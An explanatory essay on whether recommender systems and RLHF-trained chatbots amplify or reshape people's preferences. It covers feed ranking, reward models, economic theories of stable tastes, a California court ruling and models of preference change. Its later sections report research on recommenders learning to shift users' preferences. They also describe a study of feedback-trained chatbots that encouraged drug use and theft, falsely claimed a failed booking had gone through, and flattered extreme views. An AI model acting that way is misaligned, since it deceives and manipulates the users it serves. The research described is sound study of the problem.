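# Will AI augment human values or distort them? The long-run effects of optimising for what people already want

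## What it means to augment or distort what people want

Many AI systems in daily use either choose what people see next, as social media feeds do, or answer what people type, as chatbots do. Companies train these systems to score well on some measure of what people want, such as clicks on posts or ratings of answers. Whether AI will augment human values or distort them is a question about the long-run effects of this practice, which might give people more of what they already wanted or lead them to want different things.

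### Preferences, values and engagement

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another at a given time. A value is a broader and more stable goal or standard, such as security or honesty, that guides many particular preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, place values at the most abstract of four layers of motivation, above short-term wants, practical goals and commitments tied to identity, and they note that the layers can conflict at the same time. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a complete record of someone's choices would still leave out much of what they care about.

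Suppose a woman named Ruth says she wants serious news but clicks on stories that outrage her. Her stated preference is for serious news, but an observer would infer from her clicks a revealed preference for outrage. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938 to study consumers through what they buy.

People like Ruth are easy to find. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young American adults one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. The participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts according to how much similar content they would like in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but their reactions showed no such preference. The final sample was only 20 people, and the researchers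 had screened out recruits who showed no gap between stated and revealed preferences, so the study illustrates the gap but doesn't show how common it is.

Stated preferences can also be misleading, so the coins aren't necessarily a more accurate measure of what people want than the clicks. The way a question is asked can partly create the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment when told its survival rate and turn against it when told the equivalent death rate.

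Companies mostly work with engagement, meaning measured use of a product, such as clicks, likes, replies, viewing time and return visits. This data is plentiful and costs little to collect, but it is ambiguous. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that a person may reply to a post because it angers her or watch a video out of temptation.

### How a feed ranks posts

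A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user, usually by predicted engagement. The best-documented example is X's (formerly Twitter's), much of the code for which the company published in March 2023. No major social media platform had published its engagement formula before, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

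Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the steps. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the software gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts she follows. A simple model thins out the pool. A neural network then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this user will reply to it, repost it, like it and so on. The estimates draw on her own history and on what people similar to her did with similar posts, which is why *Recommended Selves* (2026) compares recommenders to actuaries, who price one person's insurance from the record of people like him. Finally the software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

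score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 1.0 × P(repost) + 0.5 × P(like) + …

Suppose the network gives Ruth a 1% chance of replying to a long investigative report, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 10% chance of liking it. Once weighted, these three terms add up to 0.205. For an angry post about the same scandal, the chances are 4%, 3% and 5%, which add up to 0.595, so the angry post ranks higher even though she is half as likely to "like" it. X still added up weighted terms in the new version it published in January 2026, but the weights it released that August cut the reply weight to 5.0. If the other two weights stay as they were, the scores become 0.12 and 0.255, which narrows the gap but still ranks the angry post higher.

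The probabilities are forecasts that can be right or wrong, but the weights, as Li and Gao stress, express the platform's judgment of what each action is worth. Unless Ruth gives negative feedback on a post, which X also predicts, no part of the sum represents her stated preference for serious news.

### How a chatbot learns from ratings

A language model starts out as a system that continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through several further stages of training, of which the most important here is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps. First, developers train the language model on examples of questions with good answers. Next, they show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and use these choices to train a reward model, a second model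 that gives any answer a single number. Finally, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A reward function is any rule that assigns such scores, and here the developers estimate it from choices. The usual formula says that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

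P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that recommender systems and RLHF both rest on the assumption that people choose, with some noise, whatever they find most rewarding.

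The score is still only a stand-in for what users want, and the raters are often paid contractors rather than users. If Ruth asks a chatbot about the scandal, the tone of its reply reflects what raters preferred when they compared answers. If they liked replies that shared their indignation, indignant replies score well. Lambert describes how optimising too hard for the score makes answers better for a while and then worse. One symptom he lists is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Developers limit the damage by subtracting a penalty from the score that grows as the chatbot drifts from the model they started with.

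Developers no longer rely only on human ratings to train AI models. They also train them on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and use AI models as raters because a human comparison costs a dollar or more, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent.

### Four things that could happen to Ruth

Suppose Ruth uses her feed and her chatbot for several years. In the best case, she can tell the software in plain words what she wants, and it finds better reporting than she could have found alone. This is amplification, which gives people more power to satisfy their existing preferences without changing them.

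Mismeasurement occurs when a feed fills with outrage even though a user's wishes haven't changed, because her clicks are a poor measure of them. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for it in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* by surveying 715 X users about their values and scoring the posts in their feeds on the same scale. The "For You" feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that fitted them, according to *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. This finding concerns what the feed showed people and doesn't establish whether their values changed.

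Some economists would reply that Ruth's clicks reflect her real preference and her stated wish for serious news does not. On that view, the outrage-filled feed amplifies what she wants. Whether the feed amplifies or distorts what Ruth wants therefore depends on which of her preferences counts. It may also matter that she wishes she did not want the outrage (a second-order preference).

The third possibility is that Ruth's preferences change. After two years of angry posts she finds investigative reports dull, and if someone asks, she says so. Her stated and revealed preferences now agree, and the feed satisfies both. This is a preference shift. Most formal models of decision-making cannot represent one because they hold preferences fixed, but a dynamic-reward model lets preferences change under the AI system's influence. A shift need not be bad, since Ruth might instead have come to enjoy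 long articles on science. Distortion is a preference shift that is objectionable by some stated standard, and people disagree about the standard.

Lastly, the system may serve Ruth's considered wishes so well that it keeps her as she is. It brings her serious news on the subjects she cared about at thirty, from the angles she found reasonable then, so she rarely meets anything that might change her mind. This can happen without the system misreading her wishes or pushing her towards new ones. If her preferences become very hard to change, the result is lock-in, which could also happen to a whole society's values.

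The phrase "augment or distort" does not clearly separate these four outcomes. "Augment" usually means amplification. "Distort" covers both mismeasurement, where Ruth's wants have not changed but the software has a false picture of them, and preference shift, where the picture is accurate but her wants have changed. Lock-in fits neither word. A company that sees Ruth's click rate rise cannot tell from that number whether its software has become better at predicting her taste or her taste has moved towards what the software shows. Mismeasurement can also turn into preference shift if Ruth's taste moves to match a bad measure, which then looks like a good one. The remedies conflict, because a more accurate measure of present wishes would fix mismeasurement but might make lock-in worse.

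People have taken three positions on these outcomes. The first is that AI mainly gives people more power to get what they already want. The second is that systems trained to satisfy preferences will also change them, because changing a user's preferences may make the user easier to satisfy. The third is that serving people's present preferences is risky even when done faithfully, because it could lock in today's errors for a very long time.

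### How to read the experiments

Comparing Ruth with a neighbour who never uses a feed is not enough to show whether the feed changed her, because she may have been angrier to begin with. Experimenters avoid this problem with random assignment, in which chance determines who receives the altered feed (the treatment group) and who does not (the control group). With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference too large to be due to chance comes from the feed.

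The effect an experiment measures depends on what its control group received. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), an experiment on the platform TipTop, left control users with their usual personalised feed and altered the personalisation for treated users. This design measures what happens when existing users lose the usual ranking, but not how the platform had affected them before the experiment began.

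Researchers report effects in two main units. If 40% of the control group and 44% of the treatment group choose serious news, the effect is 4 percentage points, which can also be described as a 10% increase. For answers on a scale, researchers often use Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20, a shift of 2 points is a d of 0.1. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average treated person then scores higher than about 54% of the control group. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as rough marks for small, medium and large effects.

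Effect sizes are comparable only when they measure similar things. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a review, cites a study that followed people over time and linked social media use to a fall in self-reported mental health of 5% to 8% of a standard deviation, a d of at most 0.08. Kim and colleagues report a d of −0.669. Their participants built ideal feeds for an imaginary user, and those feeds resembled an engagement-ranked feed even less than randomly assembled ones did. The second effect is about eight times as large as the first, but it measures the difference between two sets of feeds, which can exist without any change in what people think or feel.

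Most of these experiments last weeks, but the concern is about effects over decades. If a feed moves opinion by 1 point in a six-week experiment, the result doesn't show whether the effect would stay at 1 point, fade or build up. Growth at the same rate would produce an absurd shift of about 87 points in ten years. There is some evidence that effects can persist. Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports on a study of nearly 5,000 X users in which turning on the "For You" feed moved opinions in a conservative direction, and the change outlasted a return to the chronological feed. Effects also vary by place. According to the 2022 review, paying Americans to leave social media for several weeks slightly reduced their polarisation on political issues, while a two-week version in Bosnia and Herzegovina increased a measure of hostility between ethnic groups.

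A longer experiment would help only in part. Changing one person's feed leaves her friends, newspapers and politicians on the old system, whereas changing everyone's feed would affect them too. A society's values also change as younger generations replace older ones, according to research by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart that Kanwal and Tran cite. Inglehart argued that early experience shapes people's core values, so a feed could matter a great deal by influencing the young without measurably changing any adult in six weeks. Lock-in is even harder to detect, because over six weeks a person whose values can no longer change looks the same as one whose values have not changed yet.

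## The case that AI amplifies the preferences people already have

The simplest version of this view, which the AI researcher Matthew Barnett set out in a December 2023 post, treats AI as a form of wealth. Barnett argued that if developers succeed in making AI systems "aligned", meaning that the systems try to do what their users want, the main effect would be to multiply the resources of the people alive at the time. People spend most of what they have on themselves, their families and their friends, and centuries of economic growth have not made them selfless. He therefore expected them to use AI mostly for more private consumption. Barnett meant this as a forecast and had reservations about it, partly because he thought that consumption might harm animals, and perhaps AI systems able to suffer.

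### AI as wealth

The comparison with wealth rests on Barnett's expectation that AI would be sold on the same terms as labour. People who hire a worker generally want the work done for themselves, and a worker who insisted on serving all of humanity would get fewer offers. Much of what people now do with chatbots fits this account. If Ruth asks one to check her lease, she gets roughly what she could have paid a lawyer for, and the exchange doesn't have to change what she wants.

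Barnett's comparison fits social media feeds less well, because advertisers pay for most of them, so Ruth is not the employer. Ruth would also have to think of her own ways to spend an extra $1,000, whereas a chatbot will suggest some if she asks. A closer comparison might be wealth that comes with a staff of advisers who carry out her wishes and partly shape them.

The claim about how people spend has better support. Barnett cited figures showing that 3.1% of American household spending went to gifts and charity in 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) reports 2.9% for 2024 in the nearest category, cash contributions, compared with 33.4% for housing and 4.6% for entertainment. FRED's *Expenditures* (2025), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts the average household's contributions at $2,283 in 2020, $2,755 in 2022 and $2,292 in 2024, not adjusted for inflation.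 These figures are only a rough guide to generosity, because they include alimony and child support, which few people would call altruism, and leave out volunteering and the taxes that people vote to pay for the benefit of strangers. Even after a generous correction, most spending would still go to people's own households.

Barnett's historical claim, that getting richer doesn't make people much more altruistic, is harder to check. Five years of nearly flat giving can't settle a question about centuries, and Barnett told readers that the debate was complicated and still open. One reader suggested that once everyone is rich enough, people might run out of private uses for more money and spend the rest on moral projects, which can absorb almost any amount. Barnett replied that it is unclear whether selfish wants can ever be satisfied.

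Even if he is right on every point, his argument concerns only who benefits from people's spending. If a feed gives Ruth a new taste for luxury travel, she will spend the money on herself, and the household statistics will look the same. The share that goes to charity can stay steady while what people want for themselves changes greatly. Anyone who holds that AI amplifies wants without altering them needs a separate reason to think that tastes stay the same.

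### Stable tastes and changing prices

*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977), a famous economics paper, proposed that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. The title is a Latin saying that there is no arguing about tastes. In the paper, this means that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. Most people take the saying to mean instead that argument has to stop once two people turn out to like different things. On the paper's view, when behaviour changes, an economist should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes until they find one.

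This needs a broad idea of price. In their model, people don't want most market goods for their own sake. They combine goods with time and skill to produce the things they ultimately care about, such as health, the enjoyment of music or social standing. A household tries to get the highest value of

U(Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₘ), where each Z = f(goods, time, skills, other inputs)

Each Z is one of those ultimate objects. The function U, which represents tastes, stays fixed, while the cost of producing one more unit of Z changes. Stigler and Becker call this cost a shadow price because it isn't listed in any shop and differs from person to person.

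Stigler and Becker argue that someone can listen to more good music every year without any change in taste, because listening builds skill and skill makes each hour more rewarding. If an hour of the listener's time is worth $20 and yields two units of enjoyment, each unit costs $10. After some years of practice, the same hour yields four units and the cost of each falls to $5, so the person listens more. (Stigler and Becker's full formula also subtracts the value of the practice for later listening.)

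They treat advertising in the same way, against the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who had argued that its central function is to create desires. In their simplest version

shadow price = price of the product / g

where g is the amount of the ultimate object that the buyer believes she gets from each unit of the product. If Ruth thinks a $30 jar of face cream will do three units of good to her looks, she pays $10 a unit. An advertisement that persuades her to expect six units cuts this to $5, so she buys more, although she cares about her looks exactly as much as before.

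These equations give amplification a precise meaning: AI lowers shadow prices and leaves U alone. One of the paper's smaller models shows how much behaviour could change as a result. A shopper who buys the same item regularly can search for the best price every time or go back to the last seller out of habit. The best number of purchases between searches is

r = √(2C / δp)

where C is the cost of a search, p is the price of the item, and δ is the rate at which the result of the last search goes stale. With a search cost of $8, a price of $20 and a rate of 5% per purchase, r is 4. If an AI assistant brings the search cost down to $2, r falls to 2. The shopper now changes sellers more readily and may look less loyal, but her tastes are the same and she has only been given a cheaper way to act on them.

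Stigler and Becker's defence of stable tastes has drawbacks, however. They allow that the advertisement may persuade the buyer "correctly or incorrectly", so a successful lie counts as a price cut. In their account of heroin, each dose leaves the user less able to feel euphoria later, which raises the cost of a unit of euphoria. If the user's demand for euphoria barely responds to its cost, heroin use grows while euphoria shrinks. By the same reasoning, Ruth could spend more time on her feed each year and enjoy it less, with no change in taste. Stigler and Becker add that a heroin user who accurately foresaw all this would still be better off than if someone had stopped them, but few users of a new technology can foresee its effects on them that well.

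They also do not rule out the kind of preference shift in which Ruth, after two years of angry posts, finds investigative reports dull. Stigler and Becker could say that her underlying taste for excitement has stayed the same, and that a minute of outrage now excites her more because she has learned who the quarrelling politicians are. Even if that is right, her ranking of posts and reports has changed, and the feed helped to change it. Their theory explains the shift in terms of a stable underlying taste, which may help predict demand but does not show that AI leaves people's preferences unchanged.

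### What would refute the idea of stable tastes

Stigler and Becker say their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" because it is a claim about the world rather than about logic. They ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. They admit that it is easy to find puzzles the thesis doesn't yet explain, such as the rarity of polygamous families in modern societies, and treat these as work still to do.

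They come closest to naming a refutation when they remark that behaviour that stayed the same while prices and incomes changed might contradict their approach. Yet their theory of habit covers many such cases, because learning about a new situation takes time and effort, and people are often better off carrying on as before. A defender can nearly always rescue the general claim by pointing to some unmeasured skill, belief or cost. Whether tastes are "stable" then depends partly on whether the economist records a change in U itself or in its inputs.

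Particular applications can fail, though. If an advertisement works by changing what Ruth believes about the cream, she should return to her old purchases once she is convinced that the claim is false. If she then keeps buying the cream at the same price, the explanation based on belief is wrong. A defender might next suggest that she has become skilled at using the cream, which an experimenter could also test. Each such suggestion leads to a new prediction, and if several of these predictions failed, a change in taste would be the simpler explanation.

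Stigler and Becker write that they have not considered whether tastes differ systematically by wealth, though they also claim that nobody has explained any significant behaviour by assuming such differences. For Barnett's purposes this is the paper's most important gap, because if AI greatly increases wealth, we would want to know how tastes vary with it.

They do help him answer the suggestion that private wants might run out. They explain fashion by people's desire for social distinction, which is scarce because one person's gain in standing is largely another's loss. When everyone's income rises, each person has to spend more to avoid falling behind, so each spends more on distinction than they would if only their own income had risen. An economy made rich by AI could spend a great deal on such contests before anyone felt they had enough.

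### The feed as a mirror

Judges have recently used a version of the amplifier view to let restrictions on personalised feeds stand, a result its holders might not expect. In August 2026 the US district judge Edward Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to suspend parts of SB 976, a California law that restricts such feeds for minors. Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, had argued that the law violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Davila replied that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

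Describing the feeds as a mirror weakened the companies' First Amendment argument. A company that selects and arranges other people's speech is protected when the selection expresses something of its own, as a newspaper's choice of articles does. The companies said that their feeds did express something, roughly "we think you will find this interesting", and Meta described its message as being that users' interests and preferences "are reflected" on its services. But Davila reasoned that if a feed only returns users' interests to them, the company has added no message, and limiting the feed does not limit the company's speech. He gave the example of a platform that shows cat videos to people who have watched similar videos, even if its executives have no opinion about cats. Rules against hate speech are different because they express the company's own judgment that some content is bad.

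Davila built on earlier rulings. In 2024 the Supreme Court left open the status of feeds that simply give users "the content they appear to want". In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, placed feeds on a spectrum from those that express a platform's message to those that "reflect users' revealed preferences to them". It considered the latter probably not expressive.

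All these phrases contain a qualification. The interests are "perceived", the content is what users "appear" to want, and the preferences are revealed ones. Predictive models infer these interests and preferences, and Davila says the models estimate what will keep users engaged. The feed therefore mirrors Ruth's measured behaviour, not her stated wishes. EPIC's *Brief of Electronic Privacy Information Center and Law & Technology Scholars* (2026), filed on California's side by a privacy group and a number of academics, is one of the briefs Davila cited in support of the mirror passage. It agrees that the feeds express no message but argues more bluntly that they "often override" what users actually prefer. Its evidence includes an allegation by Massachusetts that TikTok introduced a tool for resetting one's feed, saw engagement fall because people liked using it, and then made the tool less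 effective.

MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that California has also told the appeals court that these feeds are "habit-forming, addictive". That claim fits poorly with the comparison of feeds to a mirror, but it is consistent with the legal argument that feeds express no message, since cigarettes express no message and are addictive. Davila had to decide whether the companies were saying something through their feeds, and he could answer no without deciding whether the feeds change the people who use them. His ruling is therefore weak evidence for the amplifier view, even though it uses the same language.

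Clay Calvert (2026), a legal scholar who criticises the ruling, argues in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* that if the companies' predictions are accurate, the law makes it harder for minors to find lawful content they want to see. Davila and Calvert both treat the feed as giving users what they seem to want, but they reach opposite conclusions about the law. Someone who accepts the amplifier view therefore still has to decide whether children's wants should be amplified. The ruling is preliminary, and Davila noted that further facts could change the outcome. Later in August he again declined to block the law while the companies appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

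### Can wealth and prediction change what people want?

The main objection to the amplifier view is that wealth and prediction both change people. Inglehart argued from his research on generations that people who grow up in material security care less about economic and physical safety than their parents did and more about self-expression. On this account, if AI makes the next generation much richer, that generation will also have different values. Stigler and Becker would look to prices to explain such a change. For instance, they expect rich countries to give more attention to fashion than poor ones, even if tastes are the same in both. The two explanations often fit the same facts, which is one reason the dispute has lasted.

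Barnett's narrower prediction could hold despite Inglehart's objection, since people can spend money on self-expression as selfishly as on food. His views on morality are a bigger problem for his forecast. He thinks that much of what people call morality grew out of the arrangements they use to get along with one another, and that economic forces have shaped history more than moral reasoning has. If he is right, we should expect a technology that transforms work and trade to transform morality too, which makes "more of the same" a risky forecast.

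Recommendations based on accurate predictions can also change what people want. Suppose a recommender offers Ruth a woodworking video because people similar to her enjoyed it, and she watches out of curiosity and takes up the hobby. The recommender correctly predicted that she would watch, but she had no wish to do woodworking until she saw the video. The same can happen with harmful videos. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that California told the court about a girl who lost consciousness after a "blackout challenge" video reached her feed. A model may have correctly predicted that she would watch such a video, but it would be strange to infer that she had wanted to do the challenge all along.

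Some people want their preferences changed. A man who wishes he liked exercise might gladly pay for an AI that coaxes him into it. The AI would change his everyday preferences, but it would do so to serve a second-order preference he already had. This case fits the amplifier view fairly easily. Ruth's woodworking is harder to fit, because she hadn't asked for any such change.

People who hold this view can accept that recommenders influence preferences and still argue that the influence is small. Parents, schooling, income, religion and friends shape people for decades before they start using a feed, and continue to do so afterwards. Users can also ignore what they are shown. Several large experiments that altered people's feeds found no measurable change in their political attitudes. Supporters of the view conclude that a recommender is one influence among many, and a fairly weak one, so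 the preferences it serves remain mostly the user's own.

This is a serious reply, but it confuses how much an influence explains the differences between people with how much it changes everyone. Family may explain most of the differences in people's values even while a common influence shifts everybody's. For example, parents account for much of why some people are taller than their neighbours, yet better nutrition has raised the average height of whole populations. A system that a billion people use could likewise change a society's values by influencing each person slightly, even if it explained little of how its members differ. Family and culture are also not independent of the feed, because Ruth's parents and friends have feeds of their own.

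Researchers could get better evidence by randomly assigning new users to different systems for years, such as a feed ranked by predicted viewing time and one that follows written requests. They could then offer both groups the same choices away from the platform, at the same prices and with the same information. The amplifier view would gain considerable support if the groups still wanted largely the same things and people who left either system soon returned to their earlier choices. Lasting differences would count against it, especially if each group's preferences had shifted towards what its system's training rewarded. To test Barnett's forecast, researchers would instead need to check whether the people AI makes richest keep giving away about 3% of what they spend.

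## The case that optimising for people's preferences changes them

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that software trained to get clicks can either find items the user already likes or "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He believed people with extreme political views are easier to predict than moderates, so he expected such software to push people towards the extremes. Nobody has to intend this, because training favours whatever gets more clicks.

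Predictable users are valuable to a feed because it has to guess what they will click on. Suppose Ruth is in the mood for politics on half of all days and for gardening on the other half, and the feed can't tell which mood she is in. If she clicks on 20% of the items that suit her mood and ignores the rest, the feed gets a click rate of 10% whichever subject it picks. If she came to care only about politics, the feed could get 20% by showing her politics every day, even though she would be no keener on clicking than before. But a user who ignores every item is also perfectly predictable and earns the company nothing, so Russell's argument works only if people with extreme views click often as well as predictably.

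The argument combines three claims: that the training objective rewards a system for changing people, that trained systems learn to do so, and that users have changed as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an objective can reward a behaviour that no system learns, and people can change for reasons unrelated to the objective.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would raise the system's score, "revealed" if the system would learn the behaviour given enough training, "hidden" if it would not, and "pursued" if the system actually behaves that way. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, define an incentive in much the same way. They put Russell's point more cautiously, writing that recommenders "could have" incentives to make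 users more predictable.

### A model in which preferences can change

The usual mathematical model of an AI system that acts over time is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function gives the step a score. The reward function never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their dynamic-reward model (DR-MDP) has five parts:

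M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of possible states of the world, and A is the set of actions open to the AI. Θ is the set of conditions that the person's mind can be in. Each condition θ includes everything that affects how the person judges the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in condition θ gives to action a when it takes the world from state s to state s′. T gives the probability of each next state and condition, given the current ones and the AI's action. T therefore includes the AI's influence on the person, since an action can change the condition in which the person judges the next one.

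The model leaves open whose judgement counts when a person's earlier and later preferences disagree. One natural answer is to let people judge each step as they are at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective:

U_RT = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), added up over the steps t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

The horizon, H, is the number of steps that count towards the total. The subscript t on θ means that each step is scored by the person's preferences at that step, which can change over time. Scoring every step by the person's initial preferences instead could give the system a reason to stop those preferences from changing. The real-time objective sounds fair, and training a recommender to maximise total engagement comes close to it, because each click reflects the user's preferences when she clicks.

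### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with a man called Bob. At each step an AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows him one, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and if it leaves him alone, he goes back to his natural condition. The paper lists the full set of scores for a second case with identical mathematics:

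| Who is judging | Leave Bob alone | Show a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural condition | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Bob starts out in his natural condition, so the first conspiracy theory scores −100. His changed self gives each later one +100.

| Number of steps | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
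| 3 | 3 × 10 = 30 | −100 + 2 × 100 = 100 |
| 10 | 10 × 10 = 100 | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 |

Switching back and forth doesn't help, because every switch carries a penalty of 100. The best policy over two steps is therefore to leave Bob alone, but over three or more it is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. Bob in his natural condition objects to being shown conspiracy theories, even if he would come to like them. By that standard, ten steps of them are worth −1,000, but under the real-time objective they are worth +800.

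Making the first step more unpleasant only means that it takes more steps for changing Bob to be the better policy. If the first conspiracy theory scored −10,000, changing him would still be better over any horizon of 113 steps or more. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for simple models in which a changed person can't change back. If the best long-run average score from the changed person is higher than the best from the unchanged person (for Bob, 100 per step against 10), then every optimal policy changes them when the horizon is long enough.

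The scores are invented. If Bob the conspiracy theorist gave each item only +5, there would be no reason to change him. The incentive exists only where the changed person is easier to please, and we can't infer from the model how common such people are.

A defender of the real-time objective could also accept the numbers and say that Bob should be changed, since he ends up far more satisfied. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes the scores of his two selves are on a common scale, which philosophers dispute. They also give a case in which the objective looks worse. A person originally scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once changed, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions of the person would rather be left alone, yet the policy that maximises the objective influences them at every step except the last, because the changed person scores both options higher.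 Over ten steps that policy scores 185, compared with 50 for inaction. Training a system on clicks puts both versions of Ruth on a common scale, because a click counts the same whichever version makes it.

The table comes from the example of Diana, whom an AI trainer can nudge into exercising. She dislikes the nudge while she is tired but welcomes it once she has more energy, so the same incentive can also produce a change many people would be glad of.

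### How far ahead the system looks

A myopic system, which counts only the next step, compares +10 with −100 and leaves Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues show that making recommenders myopic solves only part of the problem. A longer horizon makes slower kinds of influence possible and gives the system more time to make up for any reward lost at first, but it can also make the system account for later losses that influence causes. In their clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a click now but disillusions the reader, who then values later recommendations less. A myopic system chooses clickbait that a system with a longer horizon would avoid, which is one reason YouTube experimented with longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also make it worthwhile for the system to build up addictive habits, which take many steps to form.

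A one-step system can also cause preferences to drift, even though its training never rewards it for changing them. Suppose Ruth has a 12% chance of clicking on an angry post and a 10% chance of clicking on an investigative report, so the system shows her the angry post. If a year of this raises her chance of clicking on angry posts to 20% and lowers her chance of clicking on investigative reports to 5%, the feed has helped to change what she wants.

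The two kinds of system may then change people in different directions. A system with a long horizon favours changes that make people easier to satisfy. A one-step system causes whatever changes the most clickable items produce, and some of those may leave people bored and harder to please. Carroll and colleagues define "incentive" broadly enough to cover both cases: they include any objective whose best policies all change the person compared with doing nothing. Much earlier work treats the second kind of change as a side effect, and "influence incentive" as used here excludes it. The difference may not matter much to Ruth, but it affects the remedy. Shortening the horizon removes the reward for changing her but does nothing about drift.

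### Early simulations with recommenders

The first experiments on whether trained systems pursue these incentives used simulated users. Krueger and colleagues began with a simple test in which a system has to predict two random numbers. Both are zero on average, so zero is the best guess for each. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable in future, so a system that guesses high gives up some accuracy now to make its later predictions easier.

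Under ordinary training, the system passed the test because its guesses stayed close to zero. The researchers then added an outer layer called population-based training, which trains several copies of a system side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. This could lead to high rates of failure, even though predictions were scored the same way. Each copy was still trained only on its current error, but the outer layer compared the copies after many rounds, by which time those that had made their later predictions easier were scoring better.

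In a simulated news recommender, population-based training also made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The researchers had built the possibility of drift into the simulation, so this result shows only that changing the training method can increase it. They also tried rotating the systems among different groups of users, so that no system could benefit from changes it had caused. That worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

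Their recommender could also improve its score by driving away the people who were hard to predict. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may lose its moderate readers, and its predictions then improve even though no reader has changed their mind.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems designed to plan ahead. They trained a recommender on a simple simulated media service using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future reward of each action. The recommender learned to make recommendations that shifted the simulated users' preferences. They called this user tampering and argued that remedies for similar problems elsewhere in AI would not fix it.

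Both of these studies show what can happen if users respond as the simulation assumes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to rely less on such assumptions. They trained a model on records of users' behaviour to infer how preferences change, rather than specifying this by hand. They then used the model to estimate what shifts a recommender would cause before anyone deployed it, and used the estimates to penalise unwanted shifts. In simulation, their estimates ranked recommenders in the same order as the true figures did. Real people's preferences can't be observed directly, so the best available check is whether the model correctly predicts what people do.

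### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Chatbot companies can also train on users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up. These are free, unlike paid ratings, and help tailor replies to each user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test what such training might do. Repeatedly deploying a changing chatbot to real users would have been very costly and, given the topics they chose, possibly unethical.

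The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the chatbot answered simulated users, and another language model generated each user's rating of the conversation. Training then made replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely, and the updated chatbot went into the next round. The conversations were only one or two steps long, began from about 128,000 different prompts, and covered therapy-style talks, failed bookings, advice about a risky choice, and political questions.

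The chatbot began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, it told the user that the booking had gone through. It left out the dangers when users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and it agreed with political opinions however extreme they were. Similar changes appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model.

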